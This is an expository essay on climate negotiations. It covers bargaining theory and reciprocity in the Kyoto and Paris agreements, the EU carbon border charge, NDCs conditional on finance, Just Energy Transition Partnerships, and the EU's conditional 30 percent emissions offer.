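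Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that the EU had a weak bargaining position in climate talks, even though it had promised more than anyone else. At Kyoto, the EU offered a larger percentage cut than the United States or other rich countries, although the 1990 base year helped by letting it include the heavy emissions of the former East Germany in its starting level. By the later negotiations, the EU had already committed itself to very large cuts and had little left to trade. Other governments knew that it would not go back on those cuts if they failed to act, because European voters cared about the climate and Green parties were in government or competing for power.

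A government can therefore lose bargaining power by caring about climate change. If a less committed government says it will cut emissions only if others do, other governments may believe it, because it would be happy not to cut. The EU had the same credibility problem with its conditional offer before Copenhagen. It only had to persuade others that it would stop at its baseline promise if they did nothing, but even that was hard because its voters wanted it to do more.

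The argument applies only to threats about emissions. The EU could still threaten to withhold something else other countries want, such as money or access to its market.

### Discretion and vagueness

International cooperation usually grows slowly. Governments built the WTO and its dispute settlement procedure on decades of experience with an earlier, weaker trade agreement. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that the Kyoto Protocol gave climate negotiators no such foundation. They blame the consensus rule, precise targets that diplomats had set with little input from domestic politics, and the exemption for developing countries, which covered China, a growing trade competitor of the United States. The Montreal Protocol had also imposed duties on developing countries, but it gave them compensation and more time to comply.

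At Paris, governments avoided these obstacles by leaving each other wide discretion, and the resulting plans varied greatly. Keohane and Oppenheimer describe the American plan as very specific, and note that some observers considered it highly ambitious. China's was specific but probably not very ambitious, and Russia's was neither. Discretion also let each government write a plan that suited its own voters and industries, so it was less likely to face the kind of opposition at home that had kept the United States out of Kyoto.

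Vagueness helped governments that were unsure whether they could meet a target, or reluctant to try. Keohane and Oppenheimer pointed out that the duty to pursue measures "with the aim of" achieving a plan resembles wording in the 1992 climate convention that had proved entirely ineffective. They were even more concerned about vague rules for review, because a government has a reputation to protect only if others can see what it does. They expected a lack of transparency to lead to "unobserved reneging, accompanied by misleading governmental statements".

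That concern has partly eased, because governments have since agreed on review procedures and most have filed reports. But the reports matter only if a government faces consequences for a bad one, and whether it does depends on why governments act on climate change.

### Five reasons for a government to act

Keohane and Oppenheimer list five reasons, apart from concern for future generations, why a government might act on climate change. It may want something else that also lowers emissions, such as cleaner air. It may face pressure from its own citizens. It may hope that other states will cut their emissions in return. It may want general goodwill. For example, a small country that supports a treaty favoured by both the United States and China may find them more receptive when it later asks for aid. It may also use its international reputation to impress voters or avoid blame at home.

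Strong pressure from citizens and the benefits of clean air can be enough to make a government cut emissions without any agreement. Even governments that cared little about the climate had reason to sign the Paris Agreement, because signing earned them goodwill and a better reputation and required almost nothing of them. Opening a country's record to inspection, meeting its target and then setting a harder one are much more demanding, and a government may decide that its reputation isn't worth the effort. High participation in 2015 was therefore poor evidence of what governments would do afterwards.

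### Bargaining among rich, emerging and poor states

Keohane and Oppenheimer treat the politics after Paris as a two-level game, a term the political scientist Robert Putnam introduced in 1988. Each government bargains with other governments while trying to hold together a coalition at home, and it can agree abroad only to what it can win support for at home. They simplify by sorting states into three groups. The rich group consists of committed members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the emerging group consists of the BRICs (Brazil, Russia, India and China).

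| Group | What it wants from the others | What it can offer or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Rich states | An end to the growth of the BRICs' emissions within ten or fifteen years, then a decline | Its own cuts, money and technology |
| BRICs | Cuts by rich states, access to markets, and in some cases money and technology | Cuts in their huge present and future emissions |
| Small, poor states | Light duties, and money to adapt to a warmer climate | Their consent, and appeals to fairness |

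The bargain between rich states and the BRICs matters most. The BRICs want economic growth above all, and would like to do just enough to get others to act and to avoid sanctions. Because climate protection is a public good, they will not cut emissions deeply out of self-interest alone. Rich states would have to offer them emissions cuts of their own, technical help and money, and perhaps flexibility on trade.

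A bargain between rich and poor states is easier to reach. Small, poor countries emit little, so rich governments mainly need them to avoid increases blatant enough that the BRICs would follow. In return, the poor countries could get aid and light reporting duties. They have little reason to press the BRICs to cut emissions, because they are reluctant to make costly promises themselves and because, in 2016, China was the only BRIC with much money to offer them.

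Keohane and Oppenheimer admit that these groups are crude. They consider India and Russia much more reluctant than Brazil and China, and their figures suggest that China's 2030 deadline for reaching peak emissions required little of it. The model also assumes that governments in the rich countries are committed at the start. If a large rich state loses interest, as the United States has since done, much of what was on offer in both bargains is lost.

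### When each side pretends

The bargaining could settle at a high-level or a low-level equilibrium. In the high-level equilibrium, the BRICs cut their emissions substantially and the poor countries do not organise against the agreement. Citizens of rich countries pay a lot for this, though some of the money also serves goals unrelated to the climate. Progress in other forums, such as talks on aviation, would help, and cheaper clean energy would help even more.

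In a low-level equilibrium, rich countries and the BRICs carry on much as before, and the agreement protects their reputations. Poor countries have no real duty to cut emissions. Some of the BRICs and the poor countries pretend to fight climate change, and rich countries pretend to pay them for it. The arrangement is stable because nobody has a reason to expose the others. A donor that complained about an empty plan would draw attention to the money it had not paid.

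The wording of the Paris Agreement allows either outcome. Keohane and Oppenheimer conclude that the result depends mainly on domestic politics and on links between campaigners in different countries. Citizens of rich countries would have to demand both deep emissions cuts and money for poorer countries, and accept the cost. Campaigners would achieve more by persuading their own supporters to back costly action than by pointing at the failures of others. Keohane and Oppenheimer also say that committed countries may have to punish those that make no serious promise or break one, though this is difficult.

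The small cut that the UN now expects from the latest pledges looks closer to the low level than to the high one. But governments may have been honest about how little they intend to do, so the small cut doesn't prove pretence. The emphasis on domestic politics is probably right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because almost any result is easy to attribute to domestic politics afterwards.

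### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Thirty years earlier, Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) had distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries each lower a tariff by the same amount. In diffuse reciprocity, states measure value less strictly and may treat the whole group as their partner. A state does its share because it feels some obligation and expects the group to treat it well over time, much as neighbours help each other without keeping accounts.

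Keohane thought that neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity was a perfect way to secure cooperation. Demanding exact equivalence can block a deal when the partners disagree about what their contributions are worth, while loose obligations are easier to exploit. He also noted that under diffuse reciprocity, cooperation depends on "the continued successful functioning of the group" and not on how particular members behave. One member's failure therefore need not start a quarrel, but if members stop believing that the group as a whole is working, each loses its reason to contribute.

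The Paris Agreement is closer to diffuse reciprocity than to specific reciprocity. No article specifies how much India must do in return for a given European cut, and a government that raises its target can only hope that others will eventually raise theirs. The 2014 deal between China and the United States was closer to specific reciprocity. A written reciprocal condition in a climate plan is also closer, because it names the action a government expects from others, though often vaguely.

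Some researchers go further and describe the Paris Agreement as coordinated unilateralism, meaning that each government does what it would have done anyway and announces it at the same time as the others. If they are right, the weakness of reciprocity hardly matters, because reciprocity doesn't affect what governments do. Houskeeper (2025) disagrees in *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, because governments regularly publish and review their pledges so that each can take account of what the others do, which he regards as diffuse reciprocity.

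### The case that climate treaties have not worked

Houskeeper makes a stronger claim than Keohane and Oppenheimer. He distinguishes club reciprocity, in which members deny a benefit to a country that breaks the rules, from collective reciprocity, in which the only penalty is that the whole agreement may fail. Under collective reciprocity, a country has a reason to comply only if its own effort might decide whether the agreement succeeds. This becomes less likely as membership grows, and a country saves more by not complying when the required cuts are deeper. Houskeeper concludes that collective reciprocity can support cooperation only when the cuts are cheap and the group is small, whereas protecting the climate requires expensive cuts by many countries.

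In his view, a modest agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Its members see no reason to comply if it is too small or weak to protect the climate, and if it is large and strong enough, each is tempted to leave the work to others. This part of the argument seems overstated, because it treats climate protection as all or nothing, and an agreement that falls short can still be worth keeping. Keohane and Oppenheimer noted that the first Paris plans, even if countries kept up a similar effort for the rest of the century, would very probably miss the 2°C goal but would make a disastrous warming of 4°C much less likely.

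Houskeeper also tested whether the treaties had changed emissions. For each treaty, he compared countries that had taken on firm targets with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match their earlier emissions path. The 34 countries with Kyoto targets at first seemed to have cut their emissions by an extra 25 percent of the 1990 level, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for income and democracy. Rich democracies were more likely to accept targets, and their emissions would apparently have followed a different path even without them.

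Nearly every country has a Paris plan, so Houskeeper could not compare countries with plans to countries without them. Instead, he compared 40 countries that had promised absolute and unconditional cuts across most greenhouse gases with countries that had made looser promises. From 2016 to 2022, emissions in the countries with stricter promises were lower by 1.4 percent of their 1990 level, a difference well within the margin of error.

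Houskeeper infers that neither treaty reduced emissions, but his evidence for Paris is weaker than that. The margin of error allows for anything from a cut of about 8 percent to a rise of about 5 percent. If the Agreement pushed both groups of countries to do more, the comparison would not detect it. Houskeeper thinks this is unlikely but acknowledges that he cannot rule it out. He also left out China and India because the large amount of climate finance they had received under Kyoto would have blurred the comparison. He shows only that a stricter type of promise made no visible difference in the first seven years.

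To check his method, he applied it to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that industry had adopted to replace ozone-damaging chemicals. Members can restrict trade with countries that stay out or break the rules, and poorer members get financial help. Here he did find an effect, with HFC emissions in the countries with the strictest duties lower by about 12 percent of their 1990 level.

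Houskeeper attributes the contrast with Paris to club reciprocity. But Keohane and Oppenheimer's account of the original Montreal Protocol suggests that cost could also explain it, because replacing a few industrial chemicals is far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. Houskeeper himself says that HFC emissions may be easier to change because they are a small part of the total. One successful treaty isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded because of the threat of trade restrictions or the lower cost.

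### Can the Paris Agreement work without enforcement?

Defenders of pledge and review reply that it can work without punishing anyone. Falkner argued that it would need to mobilise pressure on governments, from their own citizens and from abroad, and create a realistic expectation that policies would become stricter. On this view, voters and campaigners can hold their government to its international promises. Keohane and Oppenheimer partly agree, since they also expect results to come from domestic politics.

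There is some evidence for this mechanism. In survey experiments reported in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), Americans' support for policies to control emissions was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the commitment was voluntary. But survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and public support did not prevent the government from leaving the Agreement.

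Other evidence suggests that review affects what people promise more than what they do. The economist Scott Barrett and a colleague had groups play a game modelled on pledge and review. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, review led the players to set higher goals and pledge more, but they gave barely more than without it. *The Ambition Trap* (2025) describes a similar danger for governments, which may announce ever bolder targets that they are unwilling or unable to carry out when they are under pressure to sound ambitious and face no penalty for failure. The ratchet could therefore lead to stronger pledges without stronger policies.

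*When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) examines ambitious goals that carry little legal obligation, such as the 1.5°C limit. Many scholars believe that such goals influence policy on human rights and development, but few had studied whether they do so in environmental agreements, so ten years after Paris, the claim that an unenforced climate goal changes policy still rested largely on comparisons with other fields.

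### Charging for carbon at the border

Keohane and Oppenheimer expected that any enforcement would have to be indirect, through trade or finance. The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) comes closest to this. It charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods, so that foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the goods as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen.

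The charge is partly reciprocal, because an importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reported that the European Commission had set detailed rules for this deduction, which explicitly recognise Turkey's emissions trading system.

As a simplified example, suppose the European carbon price is 80 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of steel abroad emits two tonnes. The importer owes 160 euros per tonne of steel. If the exporting country already charges 30 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer deducts 60 euros and owes 100. If that country raised its carbon price to 80 euros, the importer would owe nothing, and the country's treasury would collect the 160 euros. A foreign government therefore has a reason to match the European price, at least for the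 steel it sells to Europe.

The border charge, unlike a threat to emit more, falls on the goods of the country concerned. The EU can also sustain it more easily at home. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), the EU created the charge to replace the free emission permits that had protected its industry from competitors with lower carbon costs. European steelmakers thus have a reason to defend it, much as exporters have a reason to support retaliation in a trade dispute. In the ten-country example, a country gains 3 by refusing to cut, so a border charge that cost it more than 3 would make cutting its best choice, whatever the others did.

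The scheme has been fully in force since January 2026. Iceland and Norway will apply it from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). On 1 December 2026, negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend it to 417 products further down the supply chain from January 2028, though the deal still needs formal adoption. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, noted that the deal also includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes. This fits Keohane and Oppenheimer's warning that the cost to a country's own businesses limits how far it will go in penalising others.

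However, the charge has a large gap as a way of enforcing the Paris Agreement. It depends on the emissions from making a product and the carbon price its producer has paid, not on whether the exporting country has kept its climate pledge. If two countries' steel is equally dirty and their carbon prices are the same, the charge is the same even if one country has abandoned its pledge. The charge also doesn't cover emissions from cars, heating or anything a country makes for its own use. The Council of the EU, in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), says the scheme aims to promote cuts worldwide and to prevent carbon leakage, the shift of production to places with laxer climate rules. The scheme seems much better suited to preventing leakage.

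Houskeeper, who favours carbon tariffs, lists further difficulties. Officials have to verify what producers actually paid abroad, which is expensive, and the tariffs have to comply with WTO rules. Domestic industries may also use the climate as a pretext for protection. Keohane and Oppenheimer had also warned that trade sanctions could widen a conflict beyond the climate.

The most serious objection is that tariffs could be unfair to poor countries, which might have to choose between climate policies they cannot afford and losing access to an important market. Houskeeper would therefore combine tariffs with climate finance. A country that joined the club and kept its promises would avoid the tariff and also receive money to help it cut emissions.

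## Climate pledges conditional on finance and technology

When a country makes its pledge conditional on support, its threat to keep polluting without that support is easier to believe than a threat to pollute if others do. A government that cannot afford to replace its coal plants will keep running them unless someone else pays. Donors can also refuse money to one government without harming the rest, but they cannot withhold a stable climate from just one country.

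In the ten-country example, a country that cuts alone loses 3, so it gains from cutting if the others pay it more than that. The other nine gain 1 each, so each could pay 0.4, or 3.6 in total, and still be 0.6 ahead. But each would do better if the other eight paid. Countries therefore have the same incentive to free ride on payments to poor countries as on the cuts themselves.

### A plan with two targets

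Indonesia's first plan was a split NDC that requested support to move from an unconditional target to a deeper conditional one. It promised to hold 2030 emissions to 29 percent below business as usual, the level expected without new climate policies, and offered a cut of up to 41 percent with support, as Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019) describes. In 2022 the government raised the targets to 31.89 and 43.2 percent.

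Indonesia projects emissions of about 2.87 billion tonnes in 2030 under business as usual. Its 2022 plan would limit them to about 1.95 billion tonnes under the unconditional target and about 1.63 billion under the conditional one. The difference is roughly 325 million tonnes, more than Spain emits in a year.

Indonesia's deeper target depends on international finance, technology transfer and help with capacity building. The pledge sets a 2030 deadline for the emissions cut but none for the support, and it names no donor or sum. The words "up to" suggest that partial support would bring a partial cut, but the pledge doesn't specify how large a cut a given amount of money would bring. A donor would have to negotiate these terms with Indonesia before accepting the offer.

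Kenya was more definite about cost. In its 2020 plan, it promised to cut emissions 32 percent below business as usual by 2030 and estimated that the measures would cost about 17.7 billion dollars. Kenya offered to pay 21 percent of this, leaving about 14 billion for others. Donors therefore have a figure to negotiate over, but none of them is committed to paying a share.

### A foothold for equity or an Achilles heel

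The most thorough study of these conditions is *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, in which Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) examined all 168 first-round NDCs then on file. Of these, 136 depended wholly or partly on finance, technology transfer or capacity building. Many governments had not defined their conditions clearly.

Pauw and colleagues suggest that conditions on pledges could make the Paris Agreement fairer, because they give countries that did little to cause climate change a way to ask for help from those that did more. The least developed countries and small island states were more likely than others to attach conditions, which fits the priority that the Agreement gives them. But the conditions could also be a serious weakness, because a large part of what governments have promised will not happen if donors don't pay.

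The two readings are compatible, because a condition can be fair and still go unmet. The costs in the first plans suggest that many would. At the time, rich countries had promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year. According to Pauw and colleagues' summary of their results on Devpolicy, that sum would have covered the cost of the entirely conditional plans, but only about 23 percent of the cost of the partly conditional ones, which implies a total of more than 400 billion dollars for the latter. Donors were also unlikely to spend the whole 100 billion on NDCs.

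Donors also choose recipients for their own reasons. Pauw and colleagues compared the countries that asked for support with those that had received climate-related aid, and found the largest mismatch among upper-middle-income countries. In almost every income group, more countries had received climate aid than had made their plans conditional on it. Making a plan conditional was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for receiving aid.

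Pauw and colleagues recommended that countries seeking support publish credible cost estimates and investment plans, and that donors state in their own NDCs what support they intend to give. They also thought that most countries should pledge a core of measures unconditionally, including those that cost nothing or save money. The 2018 rulebook for the Paris Agreement didn't address conditions. Governments were due to revisit the guidance in 2024 but had still not agreed on it at Antalya in 2026.

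### How much depends on the conditions

Governments have since written a new round of plans. UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report* counts 127 plans from 154 parties between January 2024 and August 2026 (the EU and its 27 members file one plan together). The headline figures for this round measure how much difference the conditions make to emissions, rather than how many plans contain them.

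*The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency (PBL), covers the 104 parties that had filed new 2035 targets by March 2026. It estimates that carrying out only the unconditional parts of those targets would put global emissions in 2035 about 8 to 9 percent below the 2019 level. Carrying out the conditional parts as well would put them 11 to 12 percent below.

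UN analysts found a similar difference in a larger set of plans. In October 2026, they estimated a 6 percent cut in emissions by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets, according to an AFP report in Geo News (2026). Three percentage points of 2019 emissions equal 1.5 to 2 billion tonnes a year.

The way the UN presents its figures may understate the difference. For the 64 parties that had filed by September 2025, UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) projects emissions of 13.0 billion tonnes in 2035, or 12.3 billion with every conditional element, a gap of 0.7 billion. But the range around the first figure is 12.0 to 13.9 billion, with the same lower end as the range for full implementation, so the 13.0 billion seems to be an average that already assumes some of the conditions are met. If so, the gap between meeting none of them and meeting all of them is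 closer to 1.4 billion tonnes, a tenth of what these countries would emit.

Carrying out conditional pledges as well as unconditional ones would lower projected warming by about a fifth of a degree. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with what the temperature goals require in its annual Emissions Gap Report. According to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*, the 2025 edition projects 2.3°C of warming this century if countries carry out all their pledges, and 2.5°C if they carry out only the unconditional ones. Ten years earlier the range was 3 to 3.5°C, although UNEP's methods have changed since then.

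The outlook is worse in the 2026 edition, which projects 2.6°C of warming even if governments deliver all their NDCs and 2.8°C under current policies, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). UNEP attributes the change to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. The plans filed since the previous edition made almost no difference to the projections.

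Even if donors paid for every conditional pledge, most of the shortfall would remain. UNEP's summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the pledges with the lowest path that could still bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. If countries fully implemented all conditional NDCs, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. The conditional parts would cut emissions by perhaps 2 billion tonnes.

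Poorer countries' plans can depend on support much more than these totals suggest, because China, the United States and the EU produce a large share of the world's emissions and do not ask anyone to pay for their cuts. Indonesia's conditional target would allow 17 percent lower emissions than its unconditional target.

### What rich countries promised and what they paid

Most support conditions rest on a promise made in Copenhagen, where rich countries said they would mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, which keeps the count for the donors, put the total at 83.3 billion dollars in 2020. By its count, the total first passed 100 billion in 2022, two years late, when it reached 115.9 billion. An early UNFCCC draft of the failed Antalya decision described the goal as surpassed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 "by a growing margin".

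At the Baku conference in November 2024, governments agreed on a successor finance goal, under which rich countries are to take the lead in mobilising at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035. The same decision calls on all public and private actors to work towards 1.3 trillion dollars a year, which is closer to what developing countries had asked for. After the chair declared the decision adopted, India's delegation objected that the result was far too small.

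If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the new figure of 300 billion dollars in 2035 will buy about as much as 230 billion bought in 2024. It is also below the needs that developing countries had costed in their NDCs, which came to between 455 and 584 billion a year until 2030, according to the Baku decision. The 300 billion has to cover adaptation, such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops, as well as emissions cuts.

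Global climate finance is much larger. The AFP report cites a UN estimate of 1.9 trillion dollars a year for 2023 and 2024, up 32 percent on the previous two years. But much of the increase came from private investors and households, and the total includes electric cars and heat pumps that people in rich countries bought for themselves. A government waiting for support to close a coal plant cannot count on that money.

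Rich countries accepted the $100 billion and $300 billion finance goals collectively, without agreed national shares, so no single donor has broken a promise when the total falls short. Neither goal is tied to a particular pledge, and each developing country wrote its condition separately, so donors could meet their goal in full while Indonesia's or Kenya's condition went unmet.

### Just Energy Transition Partnerships

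A Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) comes closest to a contract between funders and a pledging government. A group of rich countries offers a stated sum to one coal-dependent country, whose government says what it will do to its power sector in return. "Just" refers to the treatment of coal workers and their towns. South Africa agreed the first partnership at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, and Indonesia and Vietnam followed a year later.

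| | South Africa | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2021 | November 2022 | December 2022 |
| Initial offer | $8.5 billion | $20 billion, half of it private | $15.5 billion, half of it private |
| What the government would do | Aim for the lower end of its 2030 emissions range of 350 to 420 million tonnes | Peak power emissions by 2030 at 290 million tonnes and get 34 percent of electricity from renewables | Peak power emissions by 2030 at 170 million tonnes and cap coal capacity at 30.2 gigawatts, rather than 37 |

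The partnerships improve on an ordinary support condition by naming the donors, the amount and a period of three to five years. They also focus on one sector, so both sides can see whether a coal plant has closed. But they are based on political declarations, and neither side can take the other to court.

Only about 4 percent of the 8.5 billion dollars offered to South Africa was grants. Most of the rest was guarantees and loans, many at below-market rates. France and Germany each lent 300 million euros in 2022. South Africa's government estimated in its investment plan that the country needed about 98 billion dollars over five years, more than eleven times the offer.

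South Africa's state power company, Eskom, closed its old Komati coal plant in October 2022, and the World Bank arranged nearly 500 million dollars, almost all of it in loans, to convert the site to solar, wind and batteries. Then the country's blackouts got worse, and Eskom postponed closing three other old plants, Camden, Grootvlei and Hendrina, until 2030.

Foreign money could do little about some of the resistance to climate plans, because a cheap loan to a government doesn't by itself assure coal miners of other work. *Tempering and enabling ambition* (Holz, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with thirty officials, campaigners and others close to the making of climate plans in Canada, the EU, Kenya and South Africa. It found that worries about who would lose out domestically tended to hold governments back. In South Africa, for example, unions had protested against closing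 ageing state-owned coal plants because they feared for their members' jobs.

In Indonesia, the two sides had trouble agreeing on what the deal covered. The 2023 investment plan set an emissions limit of 250 million tonnes for the grid only. It left out coal plants that supply nickel smelters and other factories directly, although companies were building such plants quickly. The government had also planned to retire one large plant, Cirebon-1, in 2035 instead of 2042, with help from the Asian Development Bank, but it dropped the idea in late 2025.

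Vietnam has stayed closer to its coal ceiling. Its revised power plan of April 2025 allows about 31 gigawatts of coal in 2030, slightly above the partnership's limit of 30.2 but well below the 37 it had previously planned. The partnership may have contributed to the reduction, but part of it would probably have happened anyway because banks had become reluctant to finance new coal plants in Vietnam.

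In March 2025 the United States withdrew from all three partnerships. This cut just over $1 billion from South Africa's total, which had grown to $13.8 billion, and the other donors stayed. The withdrawal may have done more harm to trust than to funding. A few weeks earlier, Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, had complained that American money had not arrived and asked why Indonesia should keep to the Paris Agreement if the United States would not.

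### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A donor wants its money to buy extra emissions cuts. The government asking for the money knows much more than the donor about what it would do without the money, and has reason to exaggerate the difference the money would make.

One way to do so is to overstate business-as-usual emissions. Suppose Indonesia's emissions in 2030, without new policies, would have been 10 percent lower than its official figure. Its unconditional target of about 1.95 billion tonnes would then be a cut of 24 percent rather than 32. A donor that paid for the conditional target would still get the extra 325 million tonnes, but Indonesia's own contribution, which makes the request look fair, would be a good deal smaller than stated. If a plan has only a conditional target, the donor pays for the overstated part of the cut.

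A government can also move cheap measures from the unconditional list to the conditional one. The ratchet gives it a reason to do so, because any measure it promises unconditionally becomes part of the minimum for its next plan. If it calls the same measure conditional, it may still be paid for it, and it risks nothing by going ahead unpaid. Taxpayers in donor countries, whose willingness to pay is already uncertain, therefore have reason to suspect even honest governments of doing this.

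Solar power shows why it is hard to tell whether a country really needs the support it asks for. According to the UNFCCC, many countries now list solar among the measures that most need support, even though it is often the cheapest way to generate electricity. They may still need the help, because a solar farm costs almost nothing to run but a lot to build, so its total cost depends heavily on the interest rate.

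Suppose a solar farm costs 100 million dollars to build and earns 10 million a year for 25 years. At 5 percent interest, the yearly repayment is about 7.1 million, and the farm makes money. At 12 percent, which is not unusual in poorer countries, the repayment is about 12.8 million, and nobody builds it. A donor that lends at 5 percent therefore causes the farm to be built, though a critic could point out that the same farm would have been profitable in Germany without aid. As interest rates and panel prices change, a measure can go from needing support to being profitable without it, or the reverse, within the life of a single NDC.

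### Donors who promise and wait

Donors can avoid their side of the bargain by not paying, by relabeling aid they would have given anyway, or by counting a loan at its full value even though the borrower will repay it with interest. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public climate finance in the OECD's figures for 2022.

Timing also makes these deals difficult, because each side would like the other to go first. Closing a coal plant early is hard to reverse, so a government that closes one before the money arrives loses its bargaining power. If the donor pays first, it has little influence over what the government does next, and a new minister may decide to run the plant for another ten years. The two sides can divide the deal into small steps, with a payment after each one, but the closure itself can't be divided, and the workers need new jobs on the day the plant closes.

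Waiting can also suit both donor and recipient. The donor keeps its money, the recipient keeps its coal plants, and each can blame the other. This resembles the low-level equilibrium that Keohane and Oppenheimer feared. Vague conditions help prolong the wait, because a government that never specified the support it needed cannot easily show that it didn't receive it.

### Has the support arrived?

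There is no agreed test for whether a finance condition has been met. For 2022, the OECD counted 115.9 billion dollars toward the 100 billion goal, while the charity Oxfam estimated the real value of the support at between 28 and 35 billion. Oxfam counted only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and gave less weight to projects in which climate was a minor aim. Both methods are defensible, so a donor and a recipient can honestly disagree about whether a condition has been met.

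In its first plan, in 2015, India pledged that about 40 percent of its power capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost international finance. It reached 40 percent in 2021, nine years early. India had received some foreign loans and benefited from cheap Chinese solar panels, but it had complained throughout that rich countries were not paying what they owed. No institution had to determine whether the support had been sufficient or India hadn't needed it. India then set a target of 50 percent, again to be met with the help of technology transfer and low-cost finance, and reached that early too.

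The usual remedy is to pay for results, at a fixed price for each tonne of avoided emissions that an independent expert confirms. Norway tried this in 2010, when it promised Indonesia up to $1 billion if it reduced deforestation. Verifiers eventually confirmed 11.2 million tonnes of avoided emissions for 2016–17, worth $56 million at $5 a tonne. Norway had still not paid by September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement. The two governments signed a new one a year later, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

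Even with a named donor, an agreed price and a verified quantity, the money took about five years to arrive. At 5 dollars a tonne, the full billion dollars would have bought only 200 million tonnes of emissions cuts, less than the conditional part of Indonesia's plan requires in 2030 alone. Cutting emissions is cheap in forests, so a price that rewards a country for protecting them would fall far short of the cost of closing a modern coal plant early.

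## Climate pledges conditional on other countries' cuts

A reciprocal condition requires other countries to cut emissions rather than provide money. Around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen conference, several rich countries attached such conditions to their 2020 targets. The EU made the most important offer.

### The EU's offer of 30 percent

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) set out the original terms of the EU's pledge. EU leaders endorsed a 30 percent cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020 as Europe's share of a new global agreement, provided that other developed countries "commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contribute "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities". Until such an agreement existed, the EU would cut emissions by at least 20 percent regardless of what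 other countries did.

The leaders repeated the offer in December 2008. The EU filed it with the UN on 28 January 2010, according to the European Commission's *European Union notifies EU emission reduction targets following Copenhagen Accord* (2010). The leaders never defined "comparable" or named anyone to judge whether other countries had done enough.

According to the EU's entry in the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014), developed countries as a group should cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels, and developing countries should keep theirs 15 to 30 percent below expected levels. These ranges could have been used to judge each group's cuts, but not a single country's.

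Even comparing two countries was difficult, because the result depended on the base year. The United States offered to cut its emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level. The EU's emissions in 2005 were already 7 percent below 1990, so its target of 20 percent below 1990 meant a cut of only 14 percent from 2005, and the United States seemed to be offering more. But measured from 1990, the American offer was a cut of just 3 or 4 percent. A technical paper by the UNFCCC secretariat illustrated how the choice of measure affects these comparisons. The Australian Government (2013) preferred to describe its target of 5 percent below 2000 as 22 percent below business as usual. All of these figures are legitimate, so most governments could find one that made their own effort look comparable.

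### Why the EU stayed at 20 percent

After Copenhagen, countries responsible for about 80 percent of global emissions had made pledges. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) nevertheless concluded that "the conditions set are clearly not met" for the EU to raise its target from 20 to 30 percent. The Commission, the EU's executive, did not test each country's pledge against the condition. It called the move to 30 percent a political decision that would depend on the international situation and the cost at home. In practice, the governments that had made the promise would decide whether they had to keep it. They made such decisions by consensus, so a single government could keep the EU at 20 percent.

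The recession had meanwhile made the offer cheaper to fulfil. By 2009, the EU's emissions were already about 14 percent below 1990 levels. The Commission lowered its estimate of what the 20 percent target would cost in 2020 from 70 billion euros to 48 billion. It estimated that reaching 30 percent would cost 81 billion, 11 billion more than its original estimate for 20 percent. Emissions within the EU would have to fall by 25 percent, with foreign credits and unused permits covering the rest.

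In July 2010, the environment ministers of Britain, France and Germany called for the EU to raise its emissions target from 20 to 30 percent. In *Benefits of 30% emissions cut for European Union*, Huhne, Borloo and Röttgen (2010) argued that the 20 percent target was too weak to drive investment, and that without a higher one Europe would lose the market for clean technology to China, Japan or the United States. They hoped a stronger target would also encourage other countries, but their case rested mainly on Europe's own interest. If they were right, the EU had no reason to wait for other countries to act before raising its target.

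The Local's *Berlin, Paris and London call for deeper CO2 cuts* (2010) reported that opponents, including the French and German economy ministers, wanted to keep the quid pro quo, which put the two ministers at odds with their own environment ministers. Business groups called the proposal "absurd", "alarming" and "naive", according to European Sources Online's *Ministers toughen stance on emissions* (2010). The Commission expected much less harm. It estimated that Europe's metal, chemical and other energy-intensive industries would lose roughly another 1 percent of production if other countries did only the minimum they had pledged.

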